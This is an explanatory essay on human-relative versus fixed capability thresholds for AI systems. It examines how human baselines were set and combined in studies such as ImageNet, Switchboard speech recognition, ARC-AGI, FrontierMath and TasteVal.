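# Human expert success rates as the reference point for AI capability thresholds

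## Two ways to decide whether an AI system can do a task

A capability threshold is a level of performance at which people agree to treat an AI system as able to do some kind of work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that many developers of the most capable AI models have promised to base their safety measures on what tests show the models can do. Published scales use similar evidence to sort AI systems into levels of autonomy or general ability. In both cases, someone has to decide from a record of successes and failures whether a system counts as able to do the work.

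The obvious way is to set a fixed threshold, such as 80%, and say that a system can do the task if it succeeds in at least that share of its attempts. The alternative is to measure how often skilled workers succeed at the same task and require the system to match that rate. Skilled workers often fail, in some kinds of work about half the time, so a system can fall well short of 80% and still be as reliable as the people who do the job for a living. On tasks where skilled workers rarely fail, a system can comfortably exceed 80% and still be much less reliable than they are.

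### Tasks, attempts and success rates

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task in its engineering notes as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. For example, the input might be a program with a bug, and the success criterion might be that the repaired program passes every one of a set of hidden checks. An attempt is one try at the task from start to finish.

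An AI model's output varies from run to run, so one attempt gives little information. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how much work AI systems can do unaided, typically gives each model eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass, so six passes in eight attempts is a success rate of 75%. Testers can calculate it for one task or for a set of tasks.

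The same arithmetic applies to people. A human baseline is the measured result of people attempting the same tasks as the AI system. The people testers recruit for this are called baseliners, and the people whose results set the threshold are the reference group.

### The two rules

Write $p_{\text{AI}}(T)$ for the AI system's success rate on task $T$, and $p_{\text{H}}(T)$ for the success rate of the reference group on that task. Under a fixed threshold, the system can do the task if

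$$p_{\text{AI}}(T) \ge c,$$

where $c$ is a number such as 0.5 or 0.8 that stays the same for every task. Under a human-relative threshold, the system can do the task if

$$p_{\text{AI}}(T) \ge p_{\text{H}}(T).$$

The right-hand side now varies by task. The human-relative threshold is stricter than the fixed threshold $c$ on tasks where people succeed more often than $c$, and more lenient where they succeed less often. The two rules give different answers only when the system's success rate lies between $c$ and the human rate.

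An invented example shows how this plays out on three office tasks.

| Task (invented figures) | People | AI system | Fixed bar, 80% | Fixed bar, 50% | Human bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine form-filling | 99% | 95% | pass | pass | fail |
| Debugging | 60% | 66% | fail | pass | pass |
| Hard troubleshooting | 25% | 40% | fail | fail | pass |

With a fixed bar of 80%, the system counts as able to fill in forms but not to debug or troubleshoot. With a bar of 50%, it also counts as able to debug. If the bar is the human success rate, the system passes on debugging and troubleshooting, the two harder tasks, but fails on forms. The failure on forms matters in practice because the system would spoil 50 forms in 1,000 and people would spoil 10. An office that replaced people with the system would have five times as many bad forms to find. The system passes on troubleshooting even though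 it fails 60 times in 100, because people fail 75 times.

Averaging over the set hides some of this. With equal weight on each task, the people succeed about 61% of the time and the system 67%, so the system exceeds the human rate for the set as a whole even though it is worse than the people at filling in forms. Readers told that a system "matches experts" on a collection of tasks should therefore ask whether the comparison was made task by task or on the average.

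Neither rule is obviously right. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, opens with a company that announces a human-level AI. The system cannot multiply 317 by 913, and its makers explain that most people cannot either. The makers are correct under a human-relative threshold if the reference group is the general public working without pencil and paper. This is some reason to distrust the rule for jobs that need the right answer. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measurements, says that when failures are costly or hard to detect, some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, a threshold based on the cost of failure rather than on how often people succeed.

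The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes the opposite complaint. It extends a curve fitted to METR's human results, estimates that people would succeed at about 3% of month-long tasks of the kind METR's trend implies, and asks why a "human-level" AI should need to succeed at 50% or 80%. The 3% is shaky, since the measured tasks all take people less than a day, and the post accepts that METR's baseliners may have lacked good incentives. But the question would still apply with a better estimate, as long as the human success rate on month-long tasks stayed below the fixed threshold.

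### Early claims of human parity

Researchers compared success rates this way long before chatbots. In the ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The standard score was the error rate, the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% for their program and 5.1% for people, which means success rates of 95.06% and 94.9%. They believed this was the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge.

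The 5.1% error rate attributed to "people" was one person's. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) tested two annotators. The first, who got 5.1% wrong, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, with 13 example photographs on screen for every category. The second practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an estimated error rate of 6.8% on the first annotator's images and 5.8% on the second's, so it was below human level if the first annotator is the reference and far above it if the second is. The study also calculated a combined human score, counting an image as correct if at least one annotator got it right. On the 204 images that both had labelled, the combined human error rate was 2.4%, and GoogLeNet's was 4.9%. The "human" error rate on this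 test could therefore be anything from 2.4% to 12%, depending on who is tested and how their answers are counted.

About 37% of the well-practised annotator's errors came from failing to make fine distinctions, in a dataset with more than 120 kinds of dog, and another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. He and his colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

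Speech recognition soon had its own parity claim, which was disputed more sharply. The claim rested on word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, as a share of the words spoken. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported error rates of 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers on Switchboard, a set of telephone calls between strangers. On CallHome, where the callers are friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%. To measure how professionals perform in their ordinary work, the team included the test recordings, without comment, in a weekly batch for a commercial transcription vendor, where one listener typed and another corrected.

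A group led by IBM suspected that 5.9% was too high for human error, because an older, often-quoted estimate was 4%. (Xiong and colleagues could trace that estimate only to a "personal communication".) The group therefore measured human error again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). They used three transcribers whom the vendor had chosen for the quality of their past work. Each spent 12 to 14 times the length of the recording on a first pass, and a senior colleague then checked the result. The best of the three had a final error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome.

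IBM's own system had error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome. It beat Microsoft's transcribers on both sets but lost to IBM's best transcriber on both, by a wide margin on CallHome. Saon and colleagues concluded that they had not reached parity. Both measurements seem reasonable, since "human performance" could mean either ordinary daily work or a careful best effort. But the best of three people is a demanding standard. Another of the three still had a 5.6% error rate on Switchboard after checking, which IBM's system would have narrowly beaten.

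### Rating a system by the time experts get

These claims each concerned one narrow skill. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed a human comparison for AI in general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can handle the whole range of intellectual work, and Ngo wanted to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms the majority of human experts at most kinds of intellectual task when each expert has only time $t$ to spend on the task. A one-second AGI has to beat experts at tasks such as recognising objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI also has to beat them at problem sets and most tasks in white-collar jobs, a one-month AGI at developing large software applications, and a one-year AGI at practically everything.

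The time limit applies only to the human experts, not to the AI system, and Ngo mostly sets aside how much computing power the system uses. He specifies experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or programming is neither well defined nor very relevant.

Beating most experts is also a slightly different test from matching the group's success rate. Suppose six out of ten experts succeed half the time and the other four always succeed. The group's success rate is then 70%. A system that succeeds 60% of the time does better than most of these experts but still falls short of the human-relative threshold defined above.

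One reader objected that a famous string theorist can give a one-second answer that rests on years of thought, and that the measured time leaves out those years. Ngo replied to a similar example that questions drawn from one expert's own research make an unfair comparison. This seems reasonable for a general scale, but it means that "expert" must refer to someone with normal training in the field and no head start on the particular problem.

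Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of using human working time to put AI capabilities in context. They developed it into METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, but changed the rule for passing. They measure a task's length by how long people take to do it, and they fix the success rate that the model must reach, usually at 50% and sometimes at 80%.

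### What a human bar leaves to choose

Both methods require deciding what counts as success. A fixed threshold then needs only one number, while a human bar requires deciding which people to test, under what conditions, how close a result must be to theirs to count as a match, and which level of a scale a match corresponds to.

Proposals differ widely on which people should serve as the reference point. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people across cognitive abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Ngo would use experts instead. The representative sample might almost never succeed at a debugging task, in which case nearly any AI system would pass.

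The same framework calls for testing people and AI systems under the same conditions, with identical instructions, answer format and access to tools. This is hard to arrange, so reporting standards focus on disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time and resources they had, and any important difference from the AI system's test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends similar disclosures for AI evaluations generally, and adds that evaluators should explain what limits on comparability remain.

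Success criteria are wrong more often than one might expect. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the test's designers had foreseen, but this was scored as a failure. In ImageNet, some of the labels were wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues judged about 0.3% of the images in their human test to be mislabelled, whereas Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-checked the contest's validation images and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later study used a different set of images and revised the category definitions. But both are larger than the 0.16-percentage-point gap on which He and colleagues based their claim to have passed human level.

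That gap is too small to show whether the program or the annotator was more accurate. An error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images is about 77 mistakes, and by the usual formula for sampling error, the annotator's true rate could easily be a percentage point higher or lower. Testers who want to show that a system matches humans can set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall against the human success rate that they will accept.

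Evaluators must still convert a pass into a level. Some scales define their levels by percentile, which is a position in the ranking of people by score. A system at the 50th percentile does as well as the median person in the reference group. That person's success rate may be 99% or 25%, depending on the task.

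## Choosing the people who set the bar

The human rate $p_{\text{H}}(T)$ depends on the people as much as on the task. Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI system can repair faults in its billing software. Most adults would almost never succeed. A programmer hired for the day might succeed half the time, and the engineer who has looked after the software for years might succeed 95% of the time. An AI system that succeeds 60% of the time is far better than most adults, slightly better than the hired programmer and much worse than the engineer. The company would make a different decision depending on which of these people it compared the system with.

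### Ordinary adults, novices and professionals

Ordinary adults are the natural reference group for claims about intelligence in general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, gives two reasons for its representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The researchers sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They leave out children and adults with less schooling because they want the results to bear on real-world situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education.

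They would then score both the people and the AI system on each of ten broad abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each. (Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI scale, by Morris and colleagues, also uses percentiles, but of skilled adults.) They write that a system above the median on all ten matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. The requirement is stricter than that description suggests, because someone can be above the median in reasoning and below it in social cognition. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them ($0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$). In real people the abilities are related, so the share would be larger, but still less than half.

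The same sample sets a very low bar for specialist work such as debugging. Even a score in the 99th percentile would not show that a system matches specialists. In a sample of 1,000 adults, it means only that the system did better than all but about ten people, most of whom may not be specialists in anything. The DeepMind researchers accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and they call for separate tests on the actual work before anyone deploys a system.

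Novices are people with no training in the field, whatever their general education. They are a sensible reference group when the concern is that an AI system could help unskilled people do something dangerous, because their unaided success rate is the baseline. Testers have to say how much practice a novice may have, though, because practice can matter a great deal, as the gap between the two ImageNet annotators suggests.

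For claims about jobs, working professionals are the obvious choice, but they vary widely too. The baseliners Kwa and colleagues recruited for METR's time-horizon study worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This group is stronger than a random sample of working programmers, so a system that falls a little short of them might still match the typical professional.

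Testers could set the bar higher by recruiting only top specialists. Chess and Go programs became famous for beating champions, and the question there was whether a machine could outplay the best people alive. But specialists are a poor guide to ordinary work, and each specializes in one field, so no single person is the best at a test that covers many.

### People who know the project

Skill in a field is different from knowledge of a particular project, which can greatly affect how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues at METR took a small set of pull requests (proposed code changes) from METR's own software and compared how long the software's maintainers and outside contractors needed to fix the underlying issues. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

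Longer tasks are generally harder for AI systems, so a task's length roughly predicts how often a system will succeed at it. The systems did about as well as predicted when Kwa and colleagues measured length by the contractors' times, but worse when they used the maintainers' times. In this respect, the systems resembled capable newcomers more than people who already knew the code.

This test measured speed, not success rates, but under a time limit slower people fail more often. With a limit of one hour, the maintainer in the example finishes easily, while a contractor who needs three hours fails. The evidence comes from a few tasks at one organisation, so the exact ratios may not apply to other projects. Maintainers are probably faster than contractors on those projects too, since anyone new to a large program has to spend time learning how it works.

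Which group a company should use depends on what it would do without the AI system. If it would hire a contractor, the contractor's results are the relevant ones. If it would leave the work with its own engineers, a system that matches contractors could do the work less well than they would. A contractor who stays also becomes an insider over time. Kwa and colleagues estimate that new employees begin to finish their induction and produce value after around a month.

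The choice of reference group can affect how fast AI seems to be improving. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, comes with estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that their contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest tasks. Weaker AI models succeed mostly on easy tasks, so the low estimates shorten their time horizons the most and make later progress look steeper than it would with the contractors' times. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The difference in reference group may explain part of that gap.

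### Turning many results into one number

Once testers have chosen a group, they still have to decide how to combine its members' results. Suppose five experts try the same ten tasks and solve 9, 6, 5, 5 and 5 of them. Their average success rate is 60%, and the median is 50%. The best expert solved 90%, and the group as a whole solved 100% if anyone else solved the task that the best expert missed. An AI system that solves seven of the ten tasks scores above the average and the median, but below the best expert and the group as a whole.

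The group's average success rate best predicts the result when a task goes to whichever member is free. When a few people are far stronger or weaker than the rest, the median person's success rate better describes a typical member.

The best score in a group would set a demanding bar, but it reflects luck as well as skill. If ten equally skilled experts each have a 60% chance of solving any of 20 tasks, the top scorer will solve about 76% on average, by chance alone. Testing more equally skilled people raises that figure further. The DeepMind framework considers requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, but prefers the 99th percentile because it is difficult to put a margin of error on a maximum.

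Counting a task as solved if at least one person solved it raises the bar most of all. If each of $n$ people has a probability $p$ of solving a task, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If three experts each succeed 60% of the time, all three fail with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$, so at least one succeeds 93.6% of the time. The effect is bigger on tasks that most people fail.

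| Each person's success rate | At least 1 of 3 succeeds | At least 1 of 10 succeeds | At least 2 of 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.6% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% | 62.4% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 26.4% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because experts tend to fail together when a task is badly worded or needs a trick that none of them knows. In the extreme case, three experts who each solve 60% of a set of tasks all solve the same ones, so their pooled rate is also 60%. Experts with different specialities could do better than the formula predicts, because each can solve tasks the others can't.

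The pooled figure can also make the people look too good in two ways. First, it is unfair to compare three people's pooled results with one attempt by an AI system. By the same arithmetic, a system that succeeds in 60% of its attempts would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 93.6% of the time. Second, the person counting the successes has the answer key, but experts who disagree in real work must find out which of them is right, and a team that submits one answer may choose a wrong one. Unless correct answers are easy to check, the pooled rate is higher than the rate at which the team would deliver a correct answer.

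### One study, two human bars

The ARC-AGI puzzles show how much these ways of counting can differ. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which requires no specialist knowledge. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports sessions for the second version of the test with 407 volunteers from a range of occupations. Participants received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes and another $5 for each task they solved.

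ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the test, published two human results when it launched ARC-AGI-2. The average for its human panel was 60%, and the second figure was 100% because each task was solved by at least two people within two tries. An AI system that scored 80% would have reached human level by the first figure but not by the second.

The 100% results from how the organisers chose the tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the study, explains that about nine or ten people tried each candidate task on average and that the organisers kept only the tasks that at least two of them had solved. As the table above shows, a task that only one person in five can solve has a 62% chance of passing such a filter with ten testers, and a task that one in ten can solve has a 26% chance. The 100% is also not any individual's score, because the volunteers made 13,405 attempts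 at individual test grids, about 33 each, and the typical participant saw only a small part of the collection.

Even the average depends on how it is calculated. Chollet and colleagues report that participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including those from tasks that the organisers later rejected. For the tasks the organisers kept, the figure is 66% of attempted grids, or 75% when results are aggregated by task. They count any view of a task lasting more than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked at a task for ten seconds and moved on is counted as having failed it. A stricter definition of an attempt would presumably have raised all these averages.

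Participants' scores had no clear statistical relationship with any of the background facts they reported, including occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles. Chollet and colleagues take this as evidence that the puzzles test general problem-solving. It also suggests that recruiting programmers instead of nurses, for example, would have changed this human bar very little, whereas the rule for combining results changed it by 40 percentage points. But on METR's pull requests, the choice of people made a very large difference.

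The ambiguity had already affected a comparison on the first version of the test. In ARC Prize's table, people average 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and score 98% under the at-least-two-people heading. An early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 75.7% in late 2024, above the first figure and well below the second. The people and the model worked on different sets of puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues suspect that ARC-AGI-1's sets were not equally hard. The contest that ARC Prize ran alongside the launch of ARC-AGI-2 avoided the problem by requiring a score above 85% for the grand prize, regardless of how people had scored.

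It is useful to report whether anyone solved each task, because a puzzle nobody can solve may be broken. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people recruited online, found that for 98.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried the task solved it. The study treats this as evidence that human intelligence is in principle capable of solving any of them. This is also the right comparison for asking whether AI can do everything that some human can do. But one person might solve only 64% of the tasks, and an AI system that is supposed to stand in for one person should not have to match the combined results of ten.

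### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test replaces the grids with small video games without instructions, and players have to discover both the goal and the controls. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper, bases its human reference on the number of actions players need, so a system has to be efficient as well as successful.

Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the organisers rank the players who completed it by how few actions they used and take the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. If that player needed $h$ actions and the AI system needed $a$, the system's score for the level is

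$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human count. A system that takes 20 actions where the reference player took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Levels that the system does not complete score zero, and later levels count for more.

The reference player was originally the second-best person on each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why ARC Prize switched to the median player in April 2026. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest route, so the second-best player's action count partly reflected good luck. ARC Prize says this change, together with a higher cap, raised scores by about half a percentage point. But AI systems were scoring below 1% at the time, and the effect would be much larger for a system close to human efficiency. If the second-best player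 took 10 actions and the median player 14, the switch would raise the score of a system that took 20 from 25% to 49% on that level.

The median here includes only people who finished the level. Those who gave up or got stuck have no effect on it, and many people got stuck. ARC Prize lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and participants completed the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. The public games are meant to be easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses to score AI systems. As with ARC-AGI-2, a game qualified if at least two people completed it, so the test can be "100% solvable by humans" even though most attempts fail. A typical member of the public would not score 100%, because an unfinished game cannot earn full marks.

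### Forty mathematicians and one AI model

The people who set the human bar for ARC-AGI needed no expertise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to set one for problems that demand a great deal of it. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the attempt. FrontierMath is a collection of 300 mathematics problems, the hardest of which challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. Epoch AI invited about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts to a competition at MIT, where they worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI.

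| Result on the 23 problems | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| Best team | about 26% |
| Solved by at least one team | about 35% |
| o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model | about 22% |

The model solved five problems. The average team solved between four and five, the best team solved six, and all eight teams combined solved eight. These differences are small, and one more lucky guess would have tied the model with the best team. Epoch AI sensibly describes the model and the average team as roughly level.

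The average team was probably a weak reference group for this test. Sixteen of the problems came from four advanced fields, and none of the eight teams had experts in all four. A team could fail a problem because it lacked, for example, an algebraic geometer, and that failure is weak evidence of how well algebraic geometers do. Pooling the teams fills those gaps, but it also gives people up to eight chances at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI concludes that the fair human figure for the competition is between the average and pooled scores, at around 20% to 30%. If so, it is unclear whether the model's 22% meets the human bar.

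Epoch AI also tried to estimate how people would do on all of FrontierMath, which has a smaller share of the hardest problems than the competition did. Reweighting the results by difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicted that the model would score about 37% on the full collection, and it had actually scored 19%. Epoch AI therefore doubts the method, and the adjusted human scores seem no more trustworthy than the model's.

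Each of the eight results also combines the work of a team of four or five people, and the competition did not measure what any of them could have done alone. The model was therefore compared with small teams, although someone who reads that it "outperformed humans" may assume the comparison was with individual mathematicians.

### Does "human" name anything definite?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that such problems rule out "human-level intelligence" as a definition of AGI. People differ in ability, culture, upbringing, education and the tools available to them. There is no standard set of tasks on which to compare them, no agreed way to combine their abilities, and no fixed allowance of time or other resources. In his view, calling a system "human-level" is a sociological comparison that cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

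These human trials largely support his premises. Saying without qualification that people score 60% on ARC-AGI-2, or that they score 100%, is incomplete. But his conclusion is about the unqualified word "human". The average success rate of these 407 volunteers on these puzzles, with two tries each, is a definite quantity that other researchers can check or try to reproduce with new volunteers. A threshold needs only a quantity of that kind, not a theory of what humans can do in general.

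Majumdar's own solution supports this reply. He argues that a claim about AGI is meaningful only if it specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a resource budget. A human-relative threshold must also specify the reference group and the rule for combining its results. Once all six are specified, "the system matches human performance" is either true or false, even if finding out which requires a large trial.

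He could answer that this gives up most of the phrase's appeal. People care whether an AI system is "human-level" because they hope to learn something about tasks and workers beyond the test, and a result about named people on named puzzles does not establish that. He also argues that a very small change in the mix of tasks can drop a system below a required level. This is a fair warning, but it applies equally to fixed thresholds, since an 80% success rate is also measured on particular tasks. A human bar adds a further difficulty because the people can change as well. A hospital that reads that a system matches "doctors" at diagnosis needs to know whether those doctors resemble its own, and it cannot learn this from the published success rate alone.

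## Running the human trial and deciding what counts as success

The way testers run a trial can raise or lower the doctors' success rate, even when those doctors closely resemble a hospital's own. A doctor will diagnose more cases correctly with an hour for each than with ten minutes, and will score higher if the marker accepts any defensible answer instead of requiring a particular wording.

### Recruiting and screening

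Testers usually begin by excluding people who lack the basic skills. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks that bear on biosecurity, the organisers recruited biologists and checked their CVs. Each needed a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year's experience in molecular biology or cloning, and two years' in Python programming. Screening raises the human success rate, because a biologist who cannot program would fail for reasons that have little to do with biology.

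Specialists can still get questions outside their speciality, as the mathematicians in Epoch AI's competition did. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, matched each expert to tasks in their own area. Matching also raises the human success rate, which then describes specialists working within their field rather than scientists in general.

Testers who recruit online can screen people by their track record. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) compares solving school-level arithmetic problems with judging solutions to them. Its 195 human participants had each completed more than 50 jobs on the recruitment site Prolific, with an approval rate above 99%, and had to pass three validation questions before starting. Screening out careless people raises the human success rate, which seems fair if the aim is to measure how well conscientious people do.

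Excluding people after the trial has started is riskier. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a study of how people and AI could combine their answers, left out the data of participants who failed attention checks. This is reasonable if a check is unrelated to the task, such as an instruction to tick a certain box. But if the check is an easy version of the task, it removes people who are bad at the task and makes the rest look more typical than they are. Excluding people for inattention also makes the comparison uneven if an AI system that overlooks an instruction is marked wrong instead of being excluded.

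### Instructions, tools and time

People who misunderstand what they are supposed to do will fail tasks they could have done, so clear instructions and practice questions raise the human success rate. The instruction sheet for *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, gives a maximum time of about five hours and recommends a break every 60 to 90 minutes. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests social behaviour in games where the players' interests partly conflict, takes each person ten to twelve hours, spread over several days. Without breaks, participants would probably tire and do worse on the later tasks, so their measured success rate would depend on the order of the tasks.

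The *AwarenessBench* sheet also permits pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but forbids search engines and AI chatbots. Banning search lowers the success rate of people who normally look things up at work. Testers can impose the same ban on the AI system to make the comparison even, but the result may then be of little use for predicting how the two would compare in a workplace where both have the internet.

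*SciPredict* tests people twice to account for missing background knowledge. Experts answer each question, receive background material that the organisers selected, and answer again, as the AI models do. If their success rate rises, some of the earlier failures probably came from not knowing the background. Some of the gain could also come from having a second chance to think. Testing a group twice without the material would show how large that effect is.

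The *ABC-Bench* biologists had at most five hours per task. A time limit lowers the human success rate, but how testers count unfinished attempts can matter as much as the limit. Suppose ten people start a task, five solve it, two submit a wrong answer and three run out of time. The success rate is 50% if the unfinished attempts count as failures, but 71% if the testers leave them out. Testers who report only "completed" attempts could therefore set a much higher threshold than the same trial would give under the definition of success rate used here.

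### Pay and effort

Participants on a flat hourly wage earn the same whether or not they answer carefully. *M3-BENCH* pays by the hour and lists the lack of a performance bonus as a limitation. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* pays people ten cents for each item they solve or judge correctly, which is a small sum but rewards accuracy.

Paying for each finished task discourages people from giving up, which should raise the human success rate, but it also discourages them from spending another hour checking their work. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 per finished task, so a biologist who took all five hours earned $40 an hour, while one who finished in two earned $100 an hour. Paying only for correct work would reward checking, although experts might refuse a job that could pay nothing. METR's baseliners worked under a pay scheme with its own incentives, which matter when interpreting their results.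 The size of these effects is hard to judge from trials that pay everyone the same way.

### Whether people may use AI

Testers used to monitor participants mainly to make sure they did the work, but now they also have to check that the answers are the participants' own. *ABC-Bench* told participants not to use AI, took screenshots through the hiring platform Upwork and compared submissions with AI-generated answers. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* disabled copying and pasting and warned participants that using AI would lead to rejection.

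If participants use AI without being detected, the human baseline partly measures AI performance. In the extreme case, every participant copies an answer from the model under test, and the "human" success rate is the model's own. Undetected AI use raises the human rate on tasks where AI does better than the participants and can lower it where AI does worse.

Banning AI can distort the results even when participants obey the ban. METR (2026) had this problem in an experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers. The 57 participants proposed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR found that a growing number of programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were also less likely to finish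 a task when they could not use AI, and one person finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, but it believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

The experiment measured working time, not success rates, but a human baseline that bans AI would face the same difficulty. The people who still volunteer may be unusually good at working without AI, which would raise the human success rate. Other volunteers may be out of practice or give up sooner, which would lower it. It is not obvious which effect would be larger.

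Some testers allow AI instead. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* allowed its 424 participants to use the internet and AI tools to look for information but told them not to rely exclusively on AI. It is hard to know what this measures, because one person might check a date with a chatbot while another retypes the whole question into one and submits its answer with one word changed.

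A trial that bans participants from using AI shows how the system compares with what people can do on their own. But a company whose programmers all use AI already needs to know whether the system matches those programmers with their usual tools, which requires a trial that allows AI. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish testing an AI system alone from testing people and AI as a team. They accept that both tests are useful but argue that the field too often treats the first as the only one worth doing. The team's success rate can be well above the person's, but it isn't always. Kulveit and colleagues cite one study in which people and AI together judged research evidence more accurately than either did alone, and another which found that adding an AI teammate often harmed coordination and trust.

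A bar set by people using AI assistants also changes as the assistants improve. A system could match programmers using this year's assistant, then fall short of the same programmers using next year's, without getting worse. Testers who allow AI should at least name the assistant and its version, and ideally record how people used it.

### How TasteVal strengthened its human baseline

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) allows AI for one part of the work and bans it for the rest. The test consists of eight open-ended AI research problems, which are kept secret. In an example not used in the test, the participant must choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a much larger collection in nine languages. The goal is for a small language model trained on those tokens to predict new text as well as possible.

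The participant, human or AI, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI system, the Coder, writes the code and reports the results. All participants use the same Coder, which runs on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Each participant has at most 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used for AI work, and 120 hours overall. Human participants may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

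Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before the trial, they paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review. The participants knew only roughly what problem they would be given. At least two people then attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the threshold for success.

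Nearly all of these choices raise the human score that a model has to match. The reading makes experts less likely to fail because they have missed a recent method. With the Coder, people don't have to program, so a good idea cannot fail because its inventor writes bad code. Taking the best of about three attempts per problem also rewards luck, as any group's top score does. The AI models' results are averages of six runs per problem, so the comparison is between a model's average and the best human attempt.

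Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still exceeded the bar. TasteVal scores are continuous, so the result is not a success rate. On average, the model improved on a deliberately simple starting solution by 14% more than the best expert attempts did (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%). It also used computing about 2.3 times as efficiently (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The unfamiliar set-up may have held people back. An automated monitor rejected instructions to the Coder that were too vague or that went into low-level coding details. It rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per human attempt and 0.5 per Opus 5.5 attempt, and about three-quarters of the rejections in human attempts were for missing details. People improved with practice, and the monitor rejected a 69% smaller share of their proposals in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejections used no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn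 do not see them as clear evidence that the experts underperformed. But they did take up people's effort, and a practice problem beforehand might have helped.

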